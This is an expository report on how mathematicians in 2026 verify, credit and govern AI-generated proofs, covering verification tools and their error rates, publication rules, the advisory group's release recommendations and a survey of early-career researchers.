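Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on 35 valid and 59 invalid solutions to those questions. They used a weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to simulate a reviewer facing problems too hard for it to solve. With false rejections limited to 5%, OSVerify rejected 58.0% of the invalid solutions, and 62.3% after they trained the validator on examples of real and spurious errors. When the same model instead voted 16 times on each whole solution, it rejected 35.9%.

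Suppose a journal receives 1,000 AI-written proofs, of which 100 are valid, and these filters have the same error rates on them. Each filter rejects 5 of the valid proofs and passes the other 95.

| Filter | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs passed | Proofs left to read | Proofs read per valid one found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 900 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 16 votes on the whole proof | 323 | 577 | 672 | 7.1 |
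| OSVerify | 522 | 378 | 473 | 5.0 |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 561 | 339 | 434 | 4.6 |

OSVerify halves the number of proofs left to read, but 80% of the proofs it passes are wrong. If half of the 1,000 submissions had been valid, it would have passed 475 valid proofs and 210 invalid ones, so only 31% would have been wrong. An editor therefore needs to know what share of the submissions were valid to judge how likely a passed proof is to be correct.

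A journal might not reach these rates. For each test, Nie and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the test solutions themselves, but a journal would have to set its threshold in advance. With only 35 valid solutions, a 5% limit allows only one false rejection, so the measured rates are imprecise. However, the model was weak by 2026 standards, and OSVerify did better on competition problems. With the trained validator, it rejected 89.6% of invalid solutions to problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates.

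Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with much stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed and OpenAI's internal models had missed. The main conclusions all held after revision, so a journal that rejected every paper with a real mistake would have rejected 11 papers with sound main results. The useful output for a referee is the list of errors, which the authors can then repair.

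### Checking a proof in blocks

*Pseudo-formalization* uses the structure of a Lean proof but keeps the mathematics in ordinary language. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, a language model rewrites the proof as a set of short blocks. Each block states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them, and names the other blocks it uses. The model can then compare the rewritten proof with the original and correct any discrepancies.

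Next, the model checks each block separately, assuming that the blocks supporting it are correct. Another call to the model, the calibrator, then assesses which of the objections are serious. The program can repeat the process several times and accept the proof only if every run accepts it.

For example, an attempted solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad includes a lemma that a certain set cannot contain both d and −d. A later step uses the lemma as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the lemma but has numbers of both signs. A reader following the argument could miss the change, which is easier to see when the lemma and the step that uses it are side by side in one short block.

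The team tested the method on three collections of flawed proofs. It found around 90% of the errors in 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, about as many as a model reading the proofs directly, but raised fewer false alarms. It found considerably more errors than the model reading directly did in 100 arXiv papers, which contained 109 errors that their authors had later corrected.

The team built the third collection from the referee reports on First Proof's second batch. It has 16 proofs with 24 errors that the referees marked. Block checking found a larger share of these errors than direct reading did at every level of precision, where precision is the share of a method's objections that match a marked error. The test is so small that one error more or less changes the share found by about 4 percentage points. An objection to a real mistake that the referees missed would also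 count as a false alarm.

Requiring every run to accept a proof catches more errors but also rejects more valid proofs. If each run independently rejected 5% of valid proofs, eight runs would together reject 34% of them. The two methods can be combined by having OSVerify's validator check the objections raised by block checking. Nie and colleagues tested this combination on the 200 competition solutions and, with no false rejections allowed, it rejected 92.6% of the invalid ones.

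The rewriting can also introduce mistakes. If the model silently repairs a gap while dividing the proof into blocks, every block may be correct even though the original proof was not. The comparison with the original is meant to prevent this, but a language model makes that comparison too.

### From a paper to a Lean proof

*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates research papers into Lean using two kinds of AI agent. One kind, the statement agent, looks for suitable definitions in Mathlib and in a similar library for computer science, writes any that are missing, and then writes the theorem. Once Lean accepts the code, the agent compares its meaning with the original text. The system then locks the main statement so that later agents cannot replace it with an easier one.

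Proof agents break the argument into smaller claims. Before working on these, they have to prove in Lean that the claims together imply the theorem, so they do not spend days on claims that would not prove it. Several agents can then prove different claims at once, dividing them further if necessary. They can also depart from the paper. For example, if a proof needs a number at least as large as two nonnegative numbers A and B, an agent may use A + B + 1 instead of the larger of the two because it makes later inequalities easier.

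On a test of 248 theorems whose Lean statements already existed, the system proved about 83% at the first attempt. It had more difficulty writing the statements itself. On 143 problems in theoretical computer science, nearly all of its statements compiled, but only 57–62% were faithful to the original. More than 50 statements therefore compiled but did not match the original problem, so someone still has to read the statements, as with OpenAI's ten results of August.

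OpenAI's October release had 121 problems in theoretical computer science, and 22 of them lacked a complete Lean proof. Turing Agent, running on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, completed the Lean proofs for three of those, one of which needed about a hundred intermediate claims. Outsiders can therefore certify some of a company's results without its help or its models. But a failed attempt is poor evidence against a paper, because the agents may not have found a way to formalize its proof.

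### When several models agree

A journal could send each paper to several AI reviewers and accept it if none found a mistake. How much safer this is than using one reviewer depends on whether the reviewers miss the same flaws. Suppose each model misses 20% of flawed proofs. If the misses are independent, three models all miss the same flawed proof 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. Now suppose instead that no model can detect the flaws in 15% of these proofs, and that the models miss the others independently, at a rate that keeps each model's total at 20%. Each model would perform as well as before when tested alone. The table gives the number of flawed proofs, out of 1,000, that every reviewer passes.

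| Reviewers | Independent misses | 5% of flaws invisible to all | 15% of flaws invisible to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 74 | 153 |
| 3 | 8 | 54 | 150 |
| 12 | 0 | 50 | 150 |

If AI reviewers share a blind spot, those after the second or third add almost nothing. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they very likely have some blind spots in common.

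In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) writes that he gives promising arguments to two or three other models and asks them to find what is wrong, but does not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

Nie and colleagues found something similar when they asked one model for up to 64 verdicts on the same proof. The model's ability to reject invalid proofs soon stopped improving, because extra verdicts only give a more precise estimate of its typical verdict. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) has the same problem. In that study, a model made three passes through 200 conjectures and produced 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. A new instance of the same model approved 80–85% of the answers from the first two passes and all of those from the third. The third-pass answers may all have been correct, but the same model's approval is weak evidence of that.

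In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Shurui Liu, one of OSVerify's developers, describes checking an AI-assisted proof that he wrote with two co-authors. The proof was of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checking with three leading models found nothing wrong with an early draft, but OSVerify then found a mistake that affected three places. If each round had even a 50% chance of catching the mistake, twelve independent rounds would all miss it only once in 4,096 cases, which suggests that the rounds were far from independent. Liu picked a case that favours OSVerify, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

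The same case also gives some reason for hope, because OSVerify avoided the blind spot while running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, which had taken part in the failed rounds. So the blind spot probably came partly from how those models had gone through the paper. Using different models may also help. A correspondent quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How research in math will change (from my email)* has Claude and ChatGPT referee each other's arguments and finds that they "genuinely have different insights". This is one person's impression, but a second opinion is worth having even if the models differ only sometimes.

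Idrissi points out that the models' objections often save him time. An objection can be useful even if the model raising it isn't independent, because the author can check the step in question. Human referees aren't independent of each other either, since they learn from the same textbooks and know the same reputations. Lean's kernel comes closest to an independent check on the steps of a proof, because persuasive writing has no effect on it.

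It is hard to test for errors that people and models both tend to miss. Researchers can insert errors into correct papers, but *K2-Horizon* warns that these may look unnatural. Its own test and the collection of 109 errors instead use corrections that authors made to their preprints. But somebody had to notice each of those errors, so these tests provide little evidence about the ones that both people and models tend to miss.

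The remaining option is for specialists to keep reading a random sample of the papers that AI reviewers pass. Idrissi argues for continuing audits because a system may do worse after an update or in a new subject, and nobody would notice if people had stopped checking. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of the passed papers had a major error, specialists would have to read about 300 papers and find no major errors. At 40 hours each, that is 12,000 hours, or more than two years for the 100 experts who each had 50 hours a year to spare for the October manuscripts. To be equally sure that the rate was below 5%, they would have to read about 60 papers with the same result, which would take about half a year. Auditing is practical if people accept the 5% limit, but specialists would have to start again after a major change to the model.

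### What authors and referees now have to do

arXiv holds authors responsible for whatever an AI tool contributes to their papers. 404 Media quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section and set out the penalty in May 2026: a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. According to CERN Courier (2026), the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations of papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East explains. arXiv also requires first-time authors to find an established author who will endorse them.

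*Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that research-integrity experts supported the ban but doubted anyone could police it at scale. The ban is also narrow for mathematics. It punishes carelessness such as false citations, but it would not apply to a wrong proof with real citations and no leftover AI comments.

Journals mostly ask for disclosure. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, reports that Springer told his journal's editors it would require a statement on AI use with every new submission by the end of the year. He read 152 arXiv papers from one week in September, in two areas of mathematics. In 53 of them (34.9%), the authors said they had used AI for the mathematics. Another 85 (55.9%) had no statement, so actual use was probably higher. He wrote to all the authors, and some of those who replied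 refused to name the model they had used. He recommends that statements name each model, the sections or lemmas it was used for, and whether it was used to explore, prove or review.

Disclosure rules do little if editors ignore them. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, writes about journals outside mathematics. Within two months, three journals that required disclosure sent him papers that he considered largely AI-written and whose disclosure statements were missing or incomplete. He complained to the editors, who declined to act. He judged partly by style, so he could have been wrong about some of the papers.

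Referees often face stricter rules than authors. A commenter on *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (Daily Nous, 2026), a discussion among philosophers, says journals now often make reviewers promise not to use AI for their reports. *The Rise of AI Arbitrage in the Academic Commons* describes a trap that caught 506 reviewers in March 2026 and led to the rejection of 497 papers.

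Such bans are easier to defend when they cover the referee's judgment than when they cover error-finding, because an AI tool's objections are easy to test. Confidentiality is a better reason for caution, because a referee who uploads a manuscript shares someone else's unpublished work with a company. Authors also worry about sharing their own drafts. One reader of Gehrunger's post warned in a comment that anyone who runs an AI check on a draft before posting it could get "buckmastered", after the mathematician who asked whether OpenAI had used his Codex sessions.

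For authors willing to take that risk, Liu estimates that OSVerify takes one to five hours per paper and uses less than a tenth of a subscriber's weekly allowance. Careful authors check much more thoroughly. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) published five results whose proofs came essentially from AI. They checked and edited the proofs themselves and take responsibility for them. They worked in Banach space theory, a part of analysis, because checking requires knowing the definitions, the cited results and the field's literature.

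When authors skip this work, referees have to do it. *On AI Disclosures* (2026) describes Kretschmer's experience on the programme committee of SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that received about 50% more submissions than expected. At least 12 of the 42 papers he handled were poor and relied heavily on AI. Six were obvious, but the others took more effort to identify. Experts gave one of these good scores after reading its polished opening pages, without noticing that the later proofs had no substance. An AI check would have been useful there, because the conference's rules let committee members decide whether to read past the first ten pages.

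The people who submitted another paper admitted that they had never read it. They were testing whether an AI-generated paper could get past human referees, and they planned to use the reports to train their model further. SODA had required authors to disclose AI use, but Kretschmer calls the rule too vague to be much use and says that violators rarely faced discipline.

AI companies have begun to pay for some of the checking. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) describes a $15 million Simons Foundation effort, co-funded by Anthropic and OpenAI, to help mathematicians adapt to AI. It also lists a public repository where mathematicians can correct the citations and unclear proofs in OpenAI's October manuscripts. The mathematician posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) calculated that $5 million from an AI company for reading its papers comes to about $7,000 per paper, or perhaps seven days at a consultant's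 rates. That is roughly enough for one specialist to check each of the 722 manuscripts, but most journal and conference referees are still unpaid.

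## Rules for releasing AI-generated mathematics

Journals and preprint servers can set rules for people who submit papers. OpenAI published its October manuscripts in its own repository, where those rules did not apply. Since June 2026, mathematicians have tried to influence how such results are released, first with two public declarations and then through an advisory group.

### The Leiden Declaration

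In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at Leiden University in the Netherlands. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology then convened a working group of 16, which spent eight months drafting a statement and collecting comments. Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) published it on 2 June as the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), more than 3,000 people had signed it by late August. The total has since reached 4,445.

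Most of the requests are to mathematicians. Authors should add a section to every paper disclosing the computing resources and software they used, including language models and proof assistants. They alone are responsible for the correctness of the arguments and the completeness of the citations, and they should not credit an AI system as an author. If they cannot properly trace where the ideas came from, they should say so in the paper.

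Alper and colleagues hold that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof. They ask professional societies to set standards for AI-generated results, such as a human description of the central arguments, formal verification where appropriate, or outside review before submission. A press release or blog post may accompany a peer-reviewed paper but cannot replace it. They also want public research laboratories that do not depend on industry funding because, according to Scientific American, companies may favour questions that show off their models but matter little to mathematics.

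Rodrigo Ochigame, a member of the working group, told Gizmodo that disclosure might be the easiest request to carry out. Progress has still been slow. More than half of the September papers that De Bie read had no statement on AI use, though some may not have involved AI. Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure. He begins his own essay with an example, naming GPT-5.6 Sol, listing the four things he used it for, including a search for legal precedents, and stating that he wrote all the text himself.

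The AI companies have not followed the rule on authorship. Anthropic published its August paper under Claude's name, and OpenAI considers human bylines on AI-generated proofs dishonest. Both sides have a point, because readers use a byline to learn both who had the ideas and who is responsible for mistakes. Anthropic's note naming the people responsible was a fairly good compromise.

The declaration makes few recommendations for companies. It recommends that companies working with mathematicians meet the standards mathematicians expect of colleagues, and that companies let employees speak openly about company policy. Alper and colleagues concede that mathematicians have no role in corporate decisions comparable to their role in public policy.

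### Solved problems as a sign of understanding

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medalists published a second declaration. Tao (2026) explains in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the declaration grew out of a week of discussions among the signatories, who thought the matter too urgent for a wide consultation like the one at Leiden.

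The medalists argue that mathematicians want conceptual understanding, and that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for it. Understanding is hard to measure, so mathematicians have used solutions to famous problems as a sign of progress. This worked because solving such a problem required new ideas, which others then discussed, simplified and put into textbooks. AI companies use the same problems as benchmarks, but they can get a solution without the talks, careful writing and teaching that used to follow, so the number of solved problems can rise while understanding does not. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it.

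The medalists go further and warn that mass-produced answers could "destroy fertile ground". Mathematicians often give students problems to develop their skills, and students lose that practice once a machine has answered the problem.

András Juhász of Oxford objects to this kind of argument in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), though he doesn't name a specific statement. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics but sees no reason to keep problems unsolved "merely to protect a familiar way of working". He thinks many recent statements confuse mathematicians' fears for their jobs with the purpose of research. The medalists' remark about fertile ground implies that an open problem can be more valuable than its answer, although they do not ask anyone to leave problems unsolved.

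Answers can also be useful without an explanation. The fast test for primes, for example, now rests on a proof hardly anyone understands. Henry Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that this cannot be the normal arrangement. He considers understanding and usefulness inseparable, because people who lack understanding cannot work out which question they need answered. His argument is convincing for new areas, where finding the right question is most of the work, but less so for the prime test, because computer scientists had known for fifty years exactly what they wanted proved.

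A more awkward objection is that mathematicians themselves chose to use solutions as a proxy for insight. They gave jobs and prizes to whoever solved a problem first, and Thurston complained about the effects in 1994. If solutions no longer indicate insight, mathematicians can start rewarding insight directly, whatever the companies do. The medalists partly accept this, since they say mathematics will have to adapt. But they don't make a specific request of the companies, which OpenAI then asked for.

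### The advisory group

On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it gave no details of the results. Anyone working on a well-known problem now had to wonder whether OpenAI had already solved it.

OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to form an independent body instead and invited others to join, according to AGMAI's page, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. AGMAI has nine members: François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Gowers and Wood had worked on the rewritten unit distance proof, and Hairer was one of the 25 medalists.

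In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says that the members are unpaid and have signed nothing that restricts what they say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. The Institute for Advanced Study provides legal and technical support. These arrangements seem to make the group independent enough to criticize OpenAI, which it soon did. However, OpenAI chose whom to approach first, and its unpublished results determined the group's first task.

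Hairer expected companies to ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity. He joined anyway because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about bad releases if they refused to explain what a good one looks like. Jerome Buzzi replied in a comment that the companies could easily have hired academics to teach them the standards if they had cared. OpenAI already employed professional mathematicians when it published the August papers, so Buzzi is probably right that it had access to the knowledge. A public list of standards is still useful because outsiders can compare a release with it.

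The group asked mathematicians how AI labs should release results and received over 600 replies. The survey described the situation OpenAI had created by announcing results without details. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) reports that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported its recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and the respondents chose to take part, so the survey is better evidence of the views of people concerned about the issue than of those of the profession as a whole.

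### What the group recommended

The recommendations, published on 29 September, begin with a request that labs stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other researchers cannot use. The group expected labs to continue and wrote the rest of its advice for that case.

If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, the old rules apply. That person posts a preprint, submits it to a journal and gives talks. The other recommendations are for results that nobody yet understands, not even the people who prompted the model.

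**Attribution and writing.** Before release, the lab should search the literature for ideas related to those in the proof and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently. It should also have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. AGMAI acknowledges that models may not reach a human standard at either task, but says labs should do as much of this work as their models can rather than leave it to readers.

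The lab should deposit its papers in a repository that no AI company controls. The repository should give each paper a permanent identifier, record every later change, and preferably allow comments. AGMAI also asks labs not to treat results as marketing, which is hard for outsiders to verify because it concerns motive.

**Method.** For each result, the lab should publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. The physicist Peter Woit had proposed something similar three weeks earlier in *A Modest Proposal* (2026). It compares AI mathematics to experimental science, where a paper has to describe the set-up as well as the outcome. Other mathematicians could then adopt the method, and disputes over priority would be easier to settle. One reader answered that nobody asks human mathematicians to document how they got an idea,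 and that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most research. Woit replied that he was not concerned with reproducibility. He wants mathematicians to know what the new tools can do and how people use them, which a formal proof doesn't show.

**Formalization.** Labs should formalize proofs as far as possible and include the file that lets comparator check the theorem's statement. If this would take too long, they should state clearly how much of the paper they have formalized.

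**Selection and failures.** A lab should document how it came to use AI on each problem. If it releases many results together, it should explain how it chose the problems and how many similarly difficult problems its models failed to solve.

**Support.** The lab should pay for the work of understanding its results, in proportion to their importance and complexity. AGMAI wants nonprofit institutions that already distribute research funding, rather than the lab, to choose who gets the money. Alonso (2026), in a Spanish review titled *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, gives grants and conferences as examples. Alonso adds that the group wants fair access to the models, so that mathematics does not split between researchers with and without them. Capucci (2026) liked the suggestion that labs would help more by giving all mathematicians such access than by solving problems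 for them.

### What OpenAI did a week later

When OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts on 6 October, it said it had drawn on the group's advice. The table compares the release with the recommendations.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's release of 6 October | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Used an internal model and said it would continue such tests | Not met |
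| Release significant results as soon as possible | Published them 15 days after announcing that it had over 100 | Met |
| Find and cite related ideas | Included citations, but readers found many irrelevant | Partly met |
| Write proofs as ordinary papers | Published manuscripts, some of them very hard to read | Partly met |
| Use a repository that no lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives | Not met |
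| Make papers citable and record changes | Set rules for citation and revision, with a public log | Met |
| Give model, prompts, reasoning, time and cost for each result | Gave prompts and reasoning for ten results, and rough computing estimates | Partly met |
| Formalize as far as possible | Formalized the main results of about 300 manuscripts and promised more | Partly met |
| Explain the choice of problems and count the failures | Gave the number of problems tried, but not how it chose them | Partly met |
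| Fund human understanding through independent nonprofits | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes | Partly met |
| Give mathematicians fair access to the models | Offered 100,000 researchers its best ChatGPT models free, but not the one behind the results | Partly met |

Some of these grades are debatable. OpenAI could fairly argue it met the request on formalization, because the group allows a lab to publish first if formalizing would cause a long delay. The grade for method is generous, since ten results are under 3% of the 372 families. OpenAI promised better citations and exposition in future releases, which suggests it knew these fell short.

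AGMAI does not appear to have published an assessment of the release. The Association for Human Mathematics published one the day after the release, accusing OpenAI of borrowing AGMAI's legitimacy while ignoring its "central premise", the request to stop testing (AHM, 2026). This overstates how much AGMAI's other recommendations depend on that request, because AGMAI wrote them for labs that would not stop. But OpenAI did cite the recommendations in its post without mentioning that the first was the request to stop.

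OpenAI is continuing because tests on mathematics and other sciences help it develop tools for those fields. It could measure a good deal with unpublished questions like First Proof's, but these are scarce, and a company can learn little from them about whether its model can settle a major conjecture.

If labs did stop, most of the results would probably still arrive, but a little later. Alpöge's quick replication of half the August results suggests this. With a public model, anyone who could afford it would have the same chance of solving a problem first, and specialists could work on the problems they know best. The number of papers might even go up, because thousands of people would be prompting the same model. The request therefore addresses the companies' head start better than it addresses the verification bottleneck.

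### Other laboratories

AGMAI's advice is for any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics substantially. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances. Google's earlier paper on the Erdős problems met much of AGMAI's request about failures.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out nearly eight weeks after the recommendations. It did better than the October release on formalization but worse on writing, because it had no readable version. Alpöge had tried to produce one, so he may have done as much as he could with the model. The proof came from an internal Claude model, so Anthropic did not follow the request to stop testing either.

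### Credit, open checking and large teams

Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October to discuss how the profession should change. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that mathematicians stop giving most of the credit to the first proof of a result, particularly when anyone could get the proof from an AI tool with little work. It says that turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics should count as a research contribution, and so should an independent proof or useful partial progress, even if an AI system proves the result first.

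Departments could apply some of this right away. The Harvard report suggests that they accept explanatory videos or communication statements from job applicants, and that they consider research statements that omit future plans. The second suggestion presumably protects applicants who fear that someone with a powerful model will get to their idea first. But hiring committees would lose some of their best evidence about whether a candidate can choose good questions, a skill that matters more as machines answer more of them.

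For larger groups, the report proposes listing who did the analysis, the validation, the writing and so on, as laboratory scientists do. Where roles are unclear, the authors should collectively understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for it, even if software has checked it. This standard is looser than AGMAI's, under which one mathematician understands everything, because ten authors could meet it without any of them being able to explain the whole proof.

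Marco Trombetti, a mathematician in Naples, has built a website for sharing the work of checking AI-generated proofs. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a public collection of these proofs in which readers can point out gaps, repair them, identify earlier sources or confirm that an argument seems right. The site would record separately who generated a proof, who verified it and who "humanized" it, for example by rewriting fifty pages as five clear ones. It would also show which problems people had already tried with AI, so that others need not pay for the same computation. A separate registry, Palomar, records proofs verified in Lean.

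Trombetti has posted AI-generated solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known list of questions in group theory, without checking every detail himself. He is open about this and calls it partly the point of the experiment. But this leaves strangers to do the first check, which is the practice AGMAI wants labs to end. Readers of such a site will probably go to the problems they already care about, as they did with the October manuscripts.

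Tao proposes "big mathematics", in which large teams of people and AI systems divide the work among themselves. In the Equational Theories Project, which he launched in 2024, volunteers and software settled about 22 million questions of whether one simple algebraic law implies another. Lean checked the contributions, so participants could build on the work of people they had never met. This approach suits projects that split into many small questions with definite answers. The work of understanding one long proof is much harder to divide, and Tao, as quoted by Panidapu, calls digestion "subjective and human-paced". A large team could still share some of that work by having different people explain different parts. The Harvard report recommends shared resources and proper credit for such projects.

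### Who pays, and who can insist

The mathematician David Bessis asked in The Philadelphia Inquirer what incentive anyone has to sort out AI proofs. Money is one incentive, and the sums are fairly small. Suppose a specialist charges $1,000 a day, roughly the consultant's rate behind theHigherGeometer's estimate, and needs 40 hours to check one of the October families and another 20 working days to write an account that others can learn from. Assuming eight-hour days, the work would cost $25,000.

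| Work on all 372 families | Specialist days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One check of each | 1,860 | $1.9 million |
| A readable account of each | 7,440 | $7.4 million |
| Both | 9,300 | $9.3 million |

The computing behind the release, including failed attempts, cost between $0.4 million and $4 million by the earlier estimate. Understanding the results would therefore cost more than producing them, but the $15 million Simons Foundation effort that Anthropic and OpenAI are helping to fund could cover that cost. The 20-day figure is a guess, and a 199-page proof would take far longer.

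Specialists' time is harder to find than money. A hundred specialists with 50 spare hours a year would need about 15 years to do those 9,300 days of work. If grants freed them from teaching, each would have 93 working days to do, a little over a semester, which is feasible once. If a company released as many results every year, the specialists would spend almost half their working time on its proofs. Even if an independent nonprofit handed out the grants, the company would still have chosen the subject.

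The rules have no legal force. AHM urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, but a reader of Woit's post doubted that even a complete academic boycott would hurt the big companies much. Formal certificates have weakened the mathematicians' position further, because a company with one no longer needs outside experts to confirm that its proof is valid.

Companies still want mathematicians to say that their results matter, so public criticism has some effect. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the medalists' declaration by 22 September, and Hairer says that OpenAI's response to it led to the advisory group. The group asked OpenAI how many problems it had tried, which may be why OpenAI disclosed the number a week later, in October.

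Universities have more leverage over labs that want to work with them, because they can write conditions into a contract. They could require a lab to publish its prompts and failures, or to deposit joint results in a repository the lab does not control. Alper and colleagues want mathematical organizations to provide legal help for researchers negotiating these contracts, since the company usually has more lawyers. But a contract binds only a lab that signs it, and a company with its own mathematicians and models can do most of this work without a university.

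## Early-career mathematicians and the future supply of experts

The estimate that checking the October manuscripts would take three years assumed 100 experts who could each spare 50 hours a year. In twenty years, many of the people doing such work will be today's students or people who have yet to start a degree. In the autumn of 2026, many of these students were wondering whether to stay in mathematics.

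### A survey of 268 students and postdocs

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, asked graduate students and postdocs how AI was affecting their work and plans. All three work in MIT's mathematics department, which they surveyed first. From 17 September to 8 October, they ran a second, anonymous online survey open to any graduate student or postdoc in mathematics or an adjacent field. It spread through department mailing lists and conference group chats, and drew 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% of respondents were graduate students, and most worked in pure mathematics.

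Of the 266 people who answered a question about "the probability of you continuing in academic math after your PhD/postdoc", 69.9% said it had fallen over the last couple of months. The other figures in the table come from the survey's charts, as reported in Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026).

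| Question | Answers | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 266 | 69.9% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 262 | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 263 | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 230 | 54.8% dislike it | 31% like it |

Radar Digital also reports that 81% had at least considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to.

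Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check and warn that their own views may have affected the questions and whom they contacted. People who were worried about AI also had more reason to respond. The survey opened nine days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, when the mood may have been unusually low. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts, and everyone did before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

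On the main question, respondents also reported only whether their chance of staying had risen or fallen, not by how much, so the survey can't show how many fewer people would stay. Suppose everyone began with a 50% chance of staying, and the 9% who reported a rise each gained 10 percentage points. The number of people staying would drop by about 12% if the 70% who reported a fall each lost 10 points, and by 54% if they each lost 40.

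### How quickly could the field run short?

Suppose that mathematicians work for 35 years after qualifying, and that until now equal numbers have joined and retired each year. The table shows the effect of a permanent fall in the number of newcomers.

| Fall in newcomers | Fewer experts after 10 years | Fewer experts after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 3% | 7% |
| 54% | 15% | 31% |
| 100% | 29% | 57% |

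Even if nobody entered the field, more than two-thirds of today's experts would remain after ten years. So the verification bottleneck over the next decade probably depends more on how fast results arrive than on how many students leave.

Small subfields could run short of experts sooner. A subfield with ten qualified readers needs a newcomer only every three or four years, but it may not get one. A shortage would take a long time to fix, because a US doctorate takes five or six years and most people then need several more as a postdoc. If departments noticed a shortage in 2036, they would have to wait until the mid-2040s for new experts.

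Available admissions figures do not yet show an effect of AI. Miller and Smith report in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* that 55 major US universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026 than a year earlier. Applications from US students rose 3%, while international applications fell 21%. These figures cover all subjects, and Miller and Smith blame uncertain federal funding and immigration policy for the decline. Most of these students would have applied before the big AI results of 2026. Since admissions were already falling for other reasons, it will be hard to tell from later figures how much AI has contributed.

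Academic jobs were scarce long before AI could prove theorems. The *Mathematical and Statistical Sciences Annual Survey* (2020) from the American Mathematical Society (AMS) estimated that US departments were recruiting for 985 tenure-track posts in mathematics and statistics in 2017–18. According to the AMS, departments awarded 1,960 doctorates in those subjects that year, about two for every post. Candidates from earlier years and from abroad were also competing for these jobs.

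There are so many candidates that a 12% fall in the number who want to stay might not leave any posts empty, although the field could lose some of its best people. A cut in the number of posts would do more damage. One survey respondent imagines a university administrator choosing between a postdoc at $40,000 a year and $2,000 worth of AI for a professor, and does not trust the administrator to choose well.

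The first people to choose a career in mathematics after the summer's results had application deadlines that autumn. In *Letter to a worried student*, Madore (2026) told one of them that he could not promise anything, but that computers cannot understand things for us.

### Training and credit from the same problem

Students become experts largely by solving problems. Cohn says this is why mathematics classes assign problem sets and doctoral students write dissertations. A research problem used to give a student both practice and a publication that helped them get a job.

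One respondent's first paper came about because an older graduate student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations, which AI could now do easily. The respondent learned a lot from the project and gained a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. Another respondent spent two weeks on a proof that turned out to be wrong, and AI then immediately found a much shorter proof. This respondent has stopped doing technical proofs by hand.

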